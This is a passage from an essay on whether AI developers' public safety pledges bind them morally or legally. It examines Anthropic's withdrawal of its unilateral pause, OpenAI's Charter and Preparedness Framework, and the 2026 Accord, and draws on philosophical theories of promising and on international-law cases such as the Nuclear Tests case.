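Joseph Raz and David Owens treat promising as a power to create a duty by communicating the intention to do so, so the duty does not depend on whether anyone believes the promise. Owens holds that people often want authority over what others do for its own sake, apart from any wish to predict what they will do. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. The developer's announcement would likewise give the council the right to decide whether the developer pauses.

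For Raz, a promise creates a reason to perform and also what he calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on most of the considerations against performing. On this view, a developer that promised to pause could have weighed the pause against next quarter's sales before the announcement, but if it does so afterward, it has misunderstood its promise.

Margaret Gilbert analyses a promise as a joint commitment, in which promiser and recipient together commit themselves to a plan for the promiser to act. Each must openly express readiness to commit, and each must know that the other has. Neither can then cancel the plan alone. On this account, the developer and the council have a joint commitment if the council passes a resolution that welcomes the announcement and shelves the law in return. They probably don't if the developer only posts the announcement on its website and the council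 quietly loses interest in the law.

Under all the theories, the developer owes the council a pause if the council asked for the promise, believed it and publicly accepted it. The theories differ on cases where some of these conditions are missing, which include most AI commitments.

### Who receives a promise to the public

"The public" has no body like the city's council, which can accept a promise, complain and grant a release by vote. Stephen Darwall, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on promises, compares a promise to a gift, which takes effect only if the recipient accepts it, or at least does not reject it. Roth, in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, holds that any plausible theory must deny that unwelcome promises create obligations. But millions of people cannot each formally accept a promise, and some will never hear of it.

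Darwall's weaker condition, that nobody has rejected the promise, is easier to meet. Campaigners who say they reject the promise because they want a law instead are refusing it as a substitute for regulation, and would presumably still welcome the pause. Hallie Liberto goes further and argues that acceptance can come after the obligation begins, which allows for recipients who are absent or not yet identified. A resident who learns of the announcement a year later and begins to rely on it could then have a claim.

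A public pledge can also be treated as an oath. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths are voluntary obligations with no counterparty. A doctor who swears to follow professional standards does not need a particular patient to accept the oath. This would explain how a developer could bind itself through a pledge that nobody in particular has accepted, but it leaves unclear who could release the developer. Thomas Hobbes argued that a person bound only to himself is not bound, since whoever can bind can also release. If the pledge is owed to nobody else, the developer may be able to drop it whenever it likes.

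It is better to look for the promise's actual recipients where possible. The council can give up its own claim, but not the claims of residents or of another city that dropped a similar law. As a result, there may be no one who can fully release the developer from its promise. But the developer chose to address everyone, and it could have named a body with the power to release it, such as the council or an independent panel.

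### Companies, new boards and old promises

Principle F refers to what a speaker intends and knows, and it is not obvious that a company can intend or know anything. Raz explicitly allows institutions to hold the power to promise, but says its value to them needs a somewhat different explanation. The power gives a person more control over their own life, while a natural explanation for a company is that people need to be able to rely on it when they deal with it, as the council did. Shiffrin also treats promising as a moral power but ties it to human relationships between equals, so her account is harder to extend to a corporation and a city.

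In practice, people identify a company's intentions by its decisions. If the board approved the announcement and the executives instructed staff to prepare for a pause, the company intended to pause in every sense that mattered to the council.

The same reasoning helps when the board changes. The new directors personally promised nothing, but the council relied on the company, not on the old directors as individuals. In Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co., an American case from 1959, a board had promised a long-serving employee a pension, and after she retired a new management refused to pay. The court held the company to the promise. It applied legal rules about reliance, but the moral point is similar. A company that keeps the assets, customers and reputation it had under its old board can't plausibly discard only that board's promises. The case is harder if the company has sold its laboratory and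 the buyer never adopted the pledge. The seller then owed the council at least a warning, and should have made the pledge a condition of the sale.

### When a rival overtakes

One of the executives' three possible arguments for carrying on is that the pause has become too expensive. On Raz's account, a promise excludes this kind of consideration. The argument is also weak on Scanlon's account, because the council wanted an assurance that would hold when pausing became costly.

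Developers may say that circumstances have changed. Scanlon's special justifications for breaking a promise include emergencies and threats. Lewinsohn suggests that we might add something like the legal doctrine of force majeure, for dramatic and unforeseen changes that neither party caused, such as a pandemic. The arrival of a faster rival is much less surprising. Competition was already the main reason to doubt that developers would pause, and a company worried about it could have promised to pause only if its rivals did. Developers do have to choose between unilateral and conditional commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

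The executives' best argument is that, if their rival is reckless, keeping the promise to pause would do harm by leaving the most dangerous technology with that rival. Sufficiently serious harm does justify breaking a promise. Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, holds that stronger reasons can override the reasons for keeping a promise, so breaking one is sometimes permissible. He also argues that promises that it would be wrong to keep create a dilemma for Raz, Owens and Shiffrin. If promising is a power to create duties by declaration, either it can create a duty to do wrong, which seems absurd, or it can't, and it is unclear why not.

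However, showing that the rival is dangerous isn't enough, because the developer's own model has also crossed the threshold and carrying on would add a second dangerous model. The developer would need to explain how carrying on reduces the danger, for instance because only its model can help produce a vaccine against a weapon that someone has already made. It also gains financially from reaching that conclusion, which is a reason to let someone else check it. The obvious candidate is the council, which may agree to a release or may pass its law after all.

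If there is no time to ask, the emergency may excuse the developer from pausing, but its other obligations remain. It should still tell the council what it has done and why, limit the work to what the emergency requires, and help repair the council's loss from dropping the law.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually far-reaching commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race toward AGI without time for safety precautions. It said it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success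 within two years.

This statement meets the previous section's tests for a commitment. The company uses the verb "commit", describes its own conduct and adopts the statement in a formal document. The stated purpose is to reassure people about a danger they have reason to fear, so the statement also fits Scanlon's premises about intention and assurance. The executives of the invented developer want an exemption because a rival has overtaken it, but OpenAI had already promised to step aside for that reason, provided the rival was careful.

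The clause's conditions are hard to apply. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a project was value-aligned, and a competitor has an incentive to judge that its rivals are not. OpenAI put a number on "comes close", but only as a "typical" trigger, and forecasts of AGI differ widely. It left the amount of help to separate agreements, and the other project might not want any. Outsiders could therefore seldom prove a breach. A breach would still be clear if, for example, OpenAI publicly called a rival safe and probably within a year of AGI but kept racing against it. In less clear cases, the clause at least obliges OpenAI to consider honestly whether a rival qualifies and to approach one that does.

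OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it was most likely made to the public, since OpenAI wrote in the same document that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The rival would benefit from the promise but is poorly placed to release OpenAI from it. The rival could decline help with its own work, but the promise to stop competing also protects everyone whom a race would endanger, and the rival could not waive it on their behalf.

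In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer do so. The omission does not establish that, because a company does not withdraw a promise by leaving it out of a later document, and OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in June. The omission is also a poor warning, because readers cannot tell whether the old clause still applies. If OpenAI has abandoned the clause, the duty to prevent losses from reliance requires the company to say so plainly, and under Principle F even that might not be enough.

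OpenAI has also changed its legal form since 2018. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. But the restructuring agreements were meant to keep the new company aligned with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the nonprofit alone can appoint the company's directors, and that the company must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. This continuity makes it hard for the new company to disown the Charter as another organisation's promise. However, the mission is broader than the clause, and directors could sincerely believe that they serve it best by continuing to compete.

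### What "morally binding" could mean for the 2026 Accord

The Accord can be "morally binding", as Trump described it, even if the companies are left to police themselves, since a duty can exist without an enforcer. But calling a text morally binding does not make it so, and the phrase means different things under different theories of promising.

On Scanlon's theory, the companies would owe the four layers of controls to the people they meant to reassure. The signed text supports this reading. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a sentence in which the signatories hold every company responsible for developing its technology safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". People who trusted the Accord would have a claim under Principle F, but those who dismissed it from the start would need Passi's version of the theory or one based on authority.

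On Gilbert's theory, the phrase would have a narrower meaning. Only Trump and the six company leaders openly expressed their readiness to commit jointly, so the signatories would owe performance chiefly to each other. Elon Musk's description of the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) fits this reading. Google could complain if Meta never hired an auditor, but a Meta user would have no claim under the joint commitment.

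Who received the promise also determines who can release the companies from it. The president could privately release them from a promise made to him, but neither he nor the other signatories could release them from one made to the public. The promise was more plausibly made to the public, because the text is about public trust and Trump posted it online.

Whichever reading is right, the companies owe only the four layers. A signatory that kept training a dangerous model would therefore not break the Accord merely by failing to pause, though it might break its Seoul commitment. A rival's progress would be a poor excuse for skipping an audit, because an audit is far less of a burden than a pause. If Congress delays a law on these controls because the companies already seem to be applying them, it will be in the same position as the invented council, and a company that plans to stop applying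 them will owe Congress a warning early enough for it to legislate.

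## Commitments that their makers can rewrite

When a developer makes a promise to the whole public, there may be nobody who can release the developer from it. Most developers avoid this problem by including an amendment clause in their safety frameworks, which lets them change the text without anyone's consent. But a company may not have promised anything if it says it will pause and also reserves the right to delete that commitment.

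Developers have three ways out of a published undertaking:

- They revise the text by a procedure they announced beforehand, such as a vote of the board, and publish the new version.
- They rely on a condition that was in the promise from the start. A developer that promised to pause "unless a rival has already released a model this dangerous" keeps its word if it carries on after such a release.
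- They remove the words and tell nobody.

A condition is the easiest to defend, because people know from the start when the promise will end. Silent removal is the hardest, since people go on relying on words that the company has stopped following. In March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had taken the 2023 White House commitments off its website. Anthropic then said that it still stood by them. A month later OpenAI issued a new Preparedness Framework with a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the list did not mention that OpenAI had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose).

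Revision by a stated procedure is harder to judge, because so much depends on what the procedure demands.

### Illusory promises

Lawyers in common-law countries such as the United States call a promise illusory when its terms let the person making it choose whether to perform. In Strong v. Sheffield (New York, 1895), a woman guaranteed her husband's debt, and the creditor promised in return to hold the note until he wanted his money. He waited about two years before demanding payment. The court still released the wife from her guarantee, because the creditor had been free to demand payment the next day and so had given nothing up.

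A speaker doesn't have to give up much freedom to make a binding promise, however. In Mattei v. Hopper, a California case from 1958, a buyer agreed to purchase land if he could find tenants on terms that satisfied him. The seller argued that the buyer could always declare himself dissatisfied. The court upheld the contract because the buyer had to judge the leases in good faith. The Seoul signatories similarly promised to proceed "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. Each company judges the risk itself, but it breaks its promise if it proceeds without an honest assessment.

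Two Texas cases concern clauses that let a company change its own arbitration terms. In In re Halliburton (2002), an employer could end its arbitration scheme only after giving ten days' notice, and could not apply changes to disputes it already knew about. The Texas Supreme Court held that the employer had bound itself. In Harris v. Blockbuster (2009), a federal court refused to enforce arbitration terms that the video rental company could change at any time, because nothing stopped it from applying new terms to old disputes.

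These rules help decide whether a contract exists, but they also help show how much freedom a speaker has given up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has a fairly typical amendment clause. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. Blockbuster's terms required less of the company, but Anthropic's clause has no notice period, and it would allow the board to rewrite a threshold after a model had crossed it.

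In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore calls the 2026 policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic does commit to following the policy until the board changes it and to telling the public when that happens. This protects people against a manager who cuts corners or an executive who quietly ignores the rules. It gives little protection against a deliberate decision by the company's leaders, which is what a promise to pause most needs to guard against.

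### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, sorted models and precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This commitment applied regardless of what ordinary competitors did. The one exception Anthropic mentioned was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

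The pause survived the next three versions. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the 2023 text as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic publishes a dated list of versions, and the changelog in version 3.4 completes it up to July 2026:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
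|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three; less detailed rules for tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; end of the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No requirement at ASL-3 to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders |
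| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | End of the unilateral pause; new safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
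| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research; fully unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of the early changes came after Anthropic had trouble meeting its rules. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and the new policy doubled the interval between evaluations, on the ground that rushing made them worse. Version 2.2 came eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic justified that revision by saying that users were more likely to cause harm by getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the danger. Both published explanations are plausible, but Anthropic was deciding how demanding its rules should be just when they had become inconvenient or were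 about to apply.

### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old promise in two. For each threshold, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that such users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

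The policy also creates a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" but public goals that it will grade itself against. The company may change them, though it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot reach it. This restriction is unusual because it covers the reasons for a change and not just the procedure. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters.

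Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. An outside review is required only when the report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and its public version omits important information. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request a review in other cases.

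An appendix still contains a duty to delay highly capable models in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The appendix requires no delay if even one nearby competitor is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. This is the most likely situation when several companies are close together at the frontier. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The appendix is looser than that, because Anthropic may be free to proceed even if no competitor has released anything.

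After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added in April that it was free to pause in other cases too, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Every company is free to pause, so the first statement adds no obligation, and the second commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

### The case for dropping it

The argument for the change runs as follows:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do.
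2. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
3. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe.
4. Anthropic promised to pause in order to make the world safer.
5. So keeping the promise in those conditions would defeat its purpose.

Anthropic makes the first three points in the policy itself, and combined with the other two, they become a reason for withdrawing a promise. Holden Karnofsky advocated the change inside the company but did not yet work there when it made the promise. According to thezvi, he goes further, holding that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals are better.

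The second step is reasonable for a long pause, though less so for a delay of a few weeks. The fourth should also count the harm done by withdrawing the promise. In its February announcement, quoted in The Indian Express, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its policy would lead other companies to adopt similar ones and would eventually shape the law. A promise to pause can serve that purpose only if others think the company will keep it even when that puts it at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz objects that the withdrawal makes future trust and coordination harder, both between AI developers and with governments.

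Even if all five steps hold, they support an exception for one situation, which Anthropic conceded "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the pause as the rule and allowed itself to continue only with strong evidence that a reckless rival was about to overtake it. Instead, it changed the rule so that it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals.

### Why critics call it a broken promise

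Anthropic could easily have foreseen competition in 2023. ChatGPT had already set off a commercial race, and Anthropic's fundraising document that spring showed that the company expected to compete in it. Its better defence is that it had expected more help from governments. The Indian Express reports that the company blamed the lack of federal agreement on regulation as well as the speed of AI development. It was reasonable in 2023 to hope for legislation but not to count on it, and a promise to hold back matters most when the law does not require restraint.

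Mowshowitz says that many people had also relied on the promise when making important decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, indirectly supports this by recalling that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another, though he doesn't say that the pause was among those practices. Others never believed in the promise. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always given too little attention to the harm that present-day AI does.

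Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, so its readers knew it could change. This answer works for details such as test intervals but less well for the pause, because Anthropic described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and a reader could fairly assume that revisions would serve that commitment. Anthropic did give some warning by announcing the change before any pause was due, and Mowshowitz credits it for that. But version 3.0 took effect on the day of the announcement, which left no time for staff, legislators or anyone else to respond first.

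The objection that Anthropic should have made a conditional promise at the outset is strong for 2023 and weaker for later versions, because a footnote in version 2.0 (October 2024) did contain a condition. It said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anyone who read the footnote before joining or investing had notice of this exception. But Anthropic said in 2026 that the situation had not arisen, so it could not yet have used the exception. Instead, it amended the policy to remove the promise, when the terms it had written would still have required it to pause.

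Anthropic therefore followed its own procedure but still broke its word, at least to people who had relied on the pause. Following the procedure meant making the change openly, which is one of the things an assurance requires. By then, California law required large developers to publish such changes.

### Clauses triggered by rivals at other companies

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to deploy only models that it rated at medium risk or below after safeguards. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective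 than the other developer's.

Unlike Anthropic's appendix, this clause leaves the safeguards in force until OpenAI can justify relaxing them. It also limits how far OpenAI can relax them, since they must stay stronger than those of the rival it is reacting to. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself, and if the rival is careless, the safeguards may still become very weak. OpenAI added the condition by amendment in April 2025, so anyone who relied on the 2023 version began doing so before the condition existed.

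Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the February 2025 revision, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It did not say how many others would be enough, or promise to announce that it was holding off on adopting the protocols. An outsider could not tell from this wording when Google DeepMind would be released from its commitments.

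Meta built the comparison with rivals into the threshold itself. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 called for stopping development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as the release of a biological weapon, and Meta could not reduce the risk. Once a rival has released a model with the same ability, Meta's model may no longer "uniquely enable" that scenario, and Meta could go ahead without amending its framework or announcing an exception. Meta would not be breaking a promise, because the condition was there from the start, but a reader could easily miss how much the word "uniquely" narrows the commitment.

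All four companies also promised at Seoul to hold back unsafe models. That promise has no exception for competition, and no single company's board can amend it. But each company sets its own thresholds. A company that, like Meta, measures risk by what its model adds to existing dangers can keep to the wording even as a rival's release loosens its obligations. Anthropic's position is more awkward, because it has written since Seoul that it cannot commit to following its own safety recommendations unless others do too.

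### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that CAIS cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The first signatories included Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, the philosophers who questioned Scanlon's account of promising. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

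The signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but it is unfair to call the February revision quiet, because Anthropic explained it in a public post and newspapers covered it widely. "Quietly" better describes the company's removal of the White House commitments from its website.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The nearest thing to a reply came the next day, when Amodei spoke at the opening of trading. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* quotes him as saying "unequivocally" that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. Taken literally, this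 goes further than Anthropic's written policy because it makes no exception for careless rivals. It resembles the buyer's promise in Mattei v. Hopper in that Anthropic judges its own confidence but has to judge honestly. So far, however, it is a spoken assurance, and the latest published text of the policy that Anthropic's board approved is weaker.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Anthropic had also postponed some launches and would experiment with waiting 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones (Entrepreneur,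 *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*).

The delay was probably not a response to the statement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The same post objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the delay ends. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with employee-like access and may be able to check the dates, but they can't make the company wait. Anthropic has argued against pausing alone, yet by its own account it is now holding back a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It evidently considers some delay on its own acceptable, and it could promise that much in its policy.

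## Whether a public declaration can bind in law by itself

Even if Anthropic's board wrote the company's current delay into its policy as a firm promise, it would be uncertain whether any court would enforce it. Whether a public declaration binds by itself depends largely on who makes it. Under international law, a state can bind itself by a public declaration even if nobody has accepted it or given anything in return. Before enforcing a company's promise, courts in the United States and England usually look for a bargain or, failing that, for somebody who relied on the promise and lost by it.

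### France's promise to stop atmospheric tests

On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. They sued in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague that decides disputes between states. France replied that the Court had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. But while the cases were pending, French officials made a series of statements about the tests, which the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) sets out in order:

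- On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests.
- On 10 June the French embassy told New Zealand that these atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last.
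- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make it the last.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to begin testing underground the next year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. He agreed that he had left out the words "in the normal course of events".

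After the September speech, Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that saying France was preparing to test underground was very different from assuring Australia that it would never test in the atmosphere again.

The Court disagreed, holding on 20 December 1974 that the statements, taken together, bound France to stop. In its view, a declaration creates a legal obligation when the state making it intends to be bound by its terms. If the state makes the declaration publicly and with that intention, nobody has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. A spoken statement can be as binding as a written one, and a president's public statements on foreign relations are acts of the state.

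The judges based this rule on good faith. States cannot cooperate without some trust in each other's word, so they may rely on such a declaration and demand that its maker respect it. France had to assume that other governments would take note of what its president said. No one could read an "arbitrary power of reconsideration" into his words.

By nine votes to six, the Court found that France had already taken on the obligation Australia wanted, so there was nothing left to decide and Australia got no order against France. Thomas Franck's *Word Made Law* describes the judgment in New Zealand's case as essentially identical, and notes that the Court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal.

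The Court's reasoning is weakest on intention. The French president clearly intended to stop the tests, but a remark at a press conference is weak evidence that he also intended to give up the legal right to resume them. France had consistently maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law, and it refused to appear before the Court. The judges seem to have inferred the intention largely from the seriousness of the subject, the speaker's office and the likelihood that others would rely on him. That comes close to basing the obligation on the expectations France had created, as Scanlon does in his moral theory.

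The obligation was also limited to what France had said. When France announced new underground tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The Court refused, because the 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

### Conditions for a binding declaration

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works on codifying international law, drew ten principles from these judgments and from the practice of states. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) is not a treaty, but it is a convenient summary of the law. For a declaration to bind a state, four main conditions have to hold:

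1. The state makes the declaration publicly and shows that it wants to be bound.
2. The speaker has authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it by virtue of their office, and other officials may have it within their own fields.
3. The terms are clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails.
4. The declaration does not conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart.

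Judges also consider the circumstances of the declaration and how other states reacted. A state may address one other state or the whole world, but the commentary on the principles advises particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee. A series of statements may create an obligation even if no single one would, as in the French case.

Some governments and lawyers were uneasy about having any such rules. The International Law Commission's rapporteur recorded the concern that states should be able to make statements without fear of taking on legal commitments. AI executives have the same worry about what their companies publish. It is a reasonable worry, because cautious states and companies would announce less if every announcement were binding.

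Once a declaration binds a state, the state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Principle 10 lists three factors to consider: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far the people or states owed the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The last is a strict test borrowed from the law of treaties. The change must be unforeseen, remove an essential basis of the undertaking, and radically transform what the state still has to do.

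Suppose a state had made Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, intending to be bound, and then withdrawn it for Anthropic's reasons. Competition between developers was too foreseeable to count as a fundamental change of circumstances, and reliance on the promise by recruits and others would weigh against withdrawal. The state's best argument would be its amendment clause, since terms about revocation come first under Principle 10. Judges would still have to decide whether the clause allowed the state to remove the central promise.

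### Later cases on vague and guarded promises

Since 1974, when it held France to its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, the International Court of Justice has usually refused to treat officials' statements as binding. In *Case Concerning the Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986), the judges considered a remark that Mali's president had made to a news agency in 1975. He had said that his government would accept an African mediation commission's decision about the border, even if the commission put the line through Mali's capital. The judges held that this did not bind Mali. They reasoned that France could hardly have made a promise to the whole world except by a unilateral declaration, whereas Mali and its neighbour could have signed an agreement and had not done so.

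This reasoning would count against treating AI commitments as binding even if the rule covered companies. The companies met government officials in person in 2023, 2024 and 2026. They could have signed contracts, but each time they and the governments settled on a voluntary text.

A promise can also fail to bind because it is too general, as the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* (2006) shows. The Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted to sue Rwanda under the Genocide Convention, but Rwanda had joined the treaty with a reservation that kept such disputes out of the Court. In 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told a UN commission that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". The Court accepted that a justice minister could sometimes bind the state on human rights matters. But it found that her statement was at most a declaration of intent, because she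 was presenting general policy and had not named the treaty or given a date.

In the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), Bolivia, which had lost its coastline to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, relied on almost a century of Chilean statements about Bolivia's wish to have one again. Chile had declared itself "willing" to seek an outlet to the sea for Bolivia and to listen to its proposals. The judges found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate but had never undertaken to do so, and that repeating the statements did not change this.

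Bolivia also argued estoppel, which stops a party from going back on a representation that another party has relied on to its detriment. The Court rejected this argument because Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its detriment or to Chile's advantage. It also found no general rule of international law that turns a legitimate expectation into an obligation. So a state that has been led to expect something must still show an undertaking, or a representation that it relied on to its detriment.

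Under these decisions, much of what AI developers have signed would not be binding. The White House signatories' statement that they "intend" to keep their commitments in force until regulation arrives is close to Rwanda's promise, and the phrase "will aim to" is close to Chile's. The Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" is much firmer. Its main weakness under international law would be the word "voluntary", which suggests that the signatories did not want to be legally bound.

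### Political commitments

States often want an agreement to be taken seriously without being enforceable in court. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act, which 33 European countries, the United States and Canada signed on 1 August 1975. The signatories accepted Europe's existing borders as inviolable and undertook to respect human rights, but they also stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. Before leaving for Helsinki, President Gerald Ford said the Act was "neither a treaty nor ... legally binding on any participating State".

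The text still had consequences. In 1976 dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to record Soviet violations, and governments raised such violations at a series of review meetings. The lawyer Oscar Schachter argued in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that a state which makes a political commitment can no longer tell the others that its conduct is none of their business. They may complain and retaliate lawfully, even though they cannot sue.

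Like the Helsinki Final Act, the companies' joint texts give governments and the other signatories a standard by which to criticise a company that signs. But the Helsinki governments met regularly to examine each other's records, and neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text set up anything comparable among the companies.

### Why the rule for states does not reach companies

The 2006 principles concern only states. States make international law by treaty and practice, and only states can be parties to contentious cases before the International Court of Justice. Companies have some rights and duties under international law, such as the right to bring claims under investment treaties, but no recognised rule lets them create international obligations for themselves by declaration.

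The difference between states and companies has a practical justification. No legislature can make rules for both France and Australia, and usually no court can hear their disputes without their consent. Much of their cooperation therefore depends on each being able to rely on the other's word. A company operates under a national legal system with contracts, regulators and statutes. Anyone who wants an enforceable promise from it can ask for a contract, or ask the legislature for a law.

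A government's presence at the announcement doesn't turn a company's promise into an international one. The Court rejected a similar argument in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company case of 1952. Iran had granted the company a concession in 1933, after Britain took the company's dispute with Iran to the League of Nations and a League official mediated. When Iran nationalised the industry, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. The Court held that it was only a contract between Iran and a company, to which Britain was not a party. Britain had done more to bring about that contract than a host government does by announcing voluntary commitments.

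The president of the United States signed the 2026 Accord, and he has the authority to bind the country. But the controls in it are for "each company" to implement, and the president did not promise that the government would make them do so. If he told other governments that the United States would guarantee the audits, he might bind the country, but the companies would still have no obligation under international law.

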